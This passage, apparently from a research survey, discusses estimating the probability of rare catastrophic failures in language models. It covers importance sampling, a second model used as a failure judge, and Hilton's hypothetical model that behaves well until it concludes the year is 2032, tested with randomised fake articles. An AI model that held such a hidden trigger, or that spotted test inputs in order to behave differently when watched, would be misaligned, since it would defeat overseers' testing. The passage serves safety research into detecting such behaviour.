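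Language models already serve as exact distributions over outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues, who fix a question and estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to it. They use an altered version of the model that gives such answers more often, then correct for the difference in probability. The text comes from the model under study, so it does not need to imitate human writing. But the result covers only that question, and specifying realistic questions remains hard.

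A second model can also be used to define failure. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This makes the event precise enough to estimate, but the estimate is then of GPT-4's verdicts, including its mistaken ones.

### Inputs that cover real text without resembling it

Inputs used to rule out a catastrophic failure may not need to be realistic, as long as they include the dangerous ones. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might notice a detail that looks wrong, such as the president's name. Hilton suggests randomising the name and other doubtful details, in the hope that at least some of the articles would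 be convincing. This amounts to a template with a realistic document around the slots.

The distribution could also be one that nobody knows how to sample from. For example, a model might misbehave only on inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. A researcher can specify this set exactly without being able to find any input in it. A method that analyzes the model's internals might still estimate how the model behaves on those inputs.

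In principle, a very low estimate of the probability of failure could rule out failures altogether. If every input the model will meet has probability at least r under the test distribution, and the total probability of failure is below r, then none of those inputs can cause a failure. But r is extremely small for long texts. Somani's ordinary GPT-2-sized model has an average loss of 3.13 per token on web text, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸⁰ for a typical 500-token passage. Wu and Hilton's experiments estimated probabilities down to 10⁻⁹.

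Hilton doesn't expect to reach such numbers by estimating the probability of each document. The hope, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions, is that a method could identify three neurons that each detect one detail of an article, and flag the danger of all three being active together without finding an article that activates them all. Wu and Hilton's methods don't do this, because they use little of the model's internal structure. Hilton described the independent-token distributions as a simple first step without much richness, but the group then moved to simpler models, and by October 2025 it was studying MLPs with random weights.
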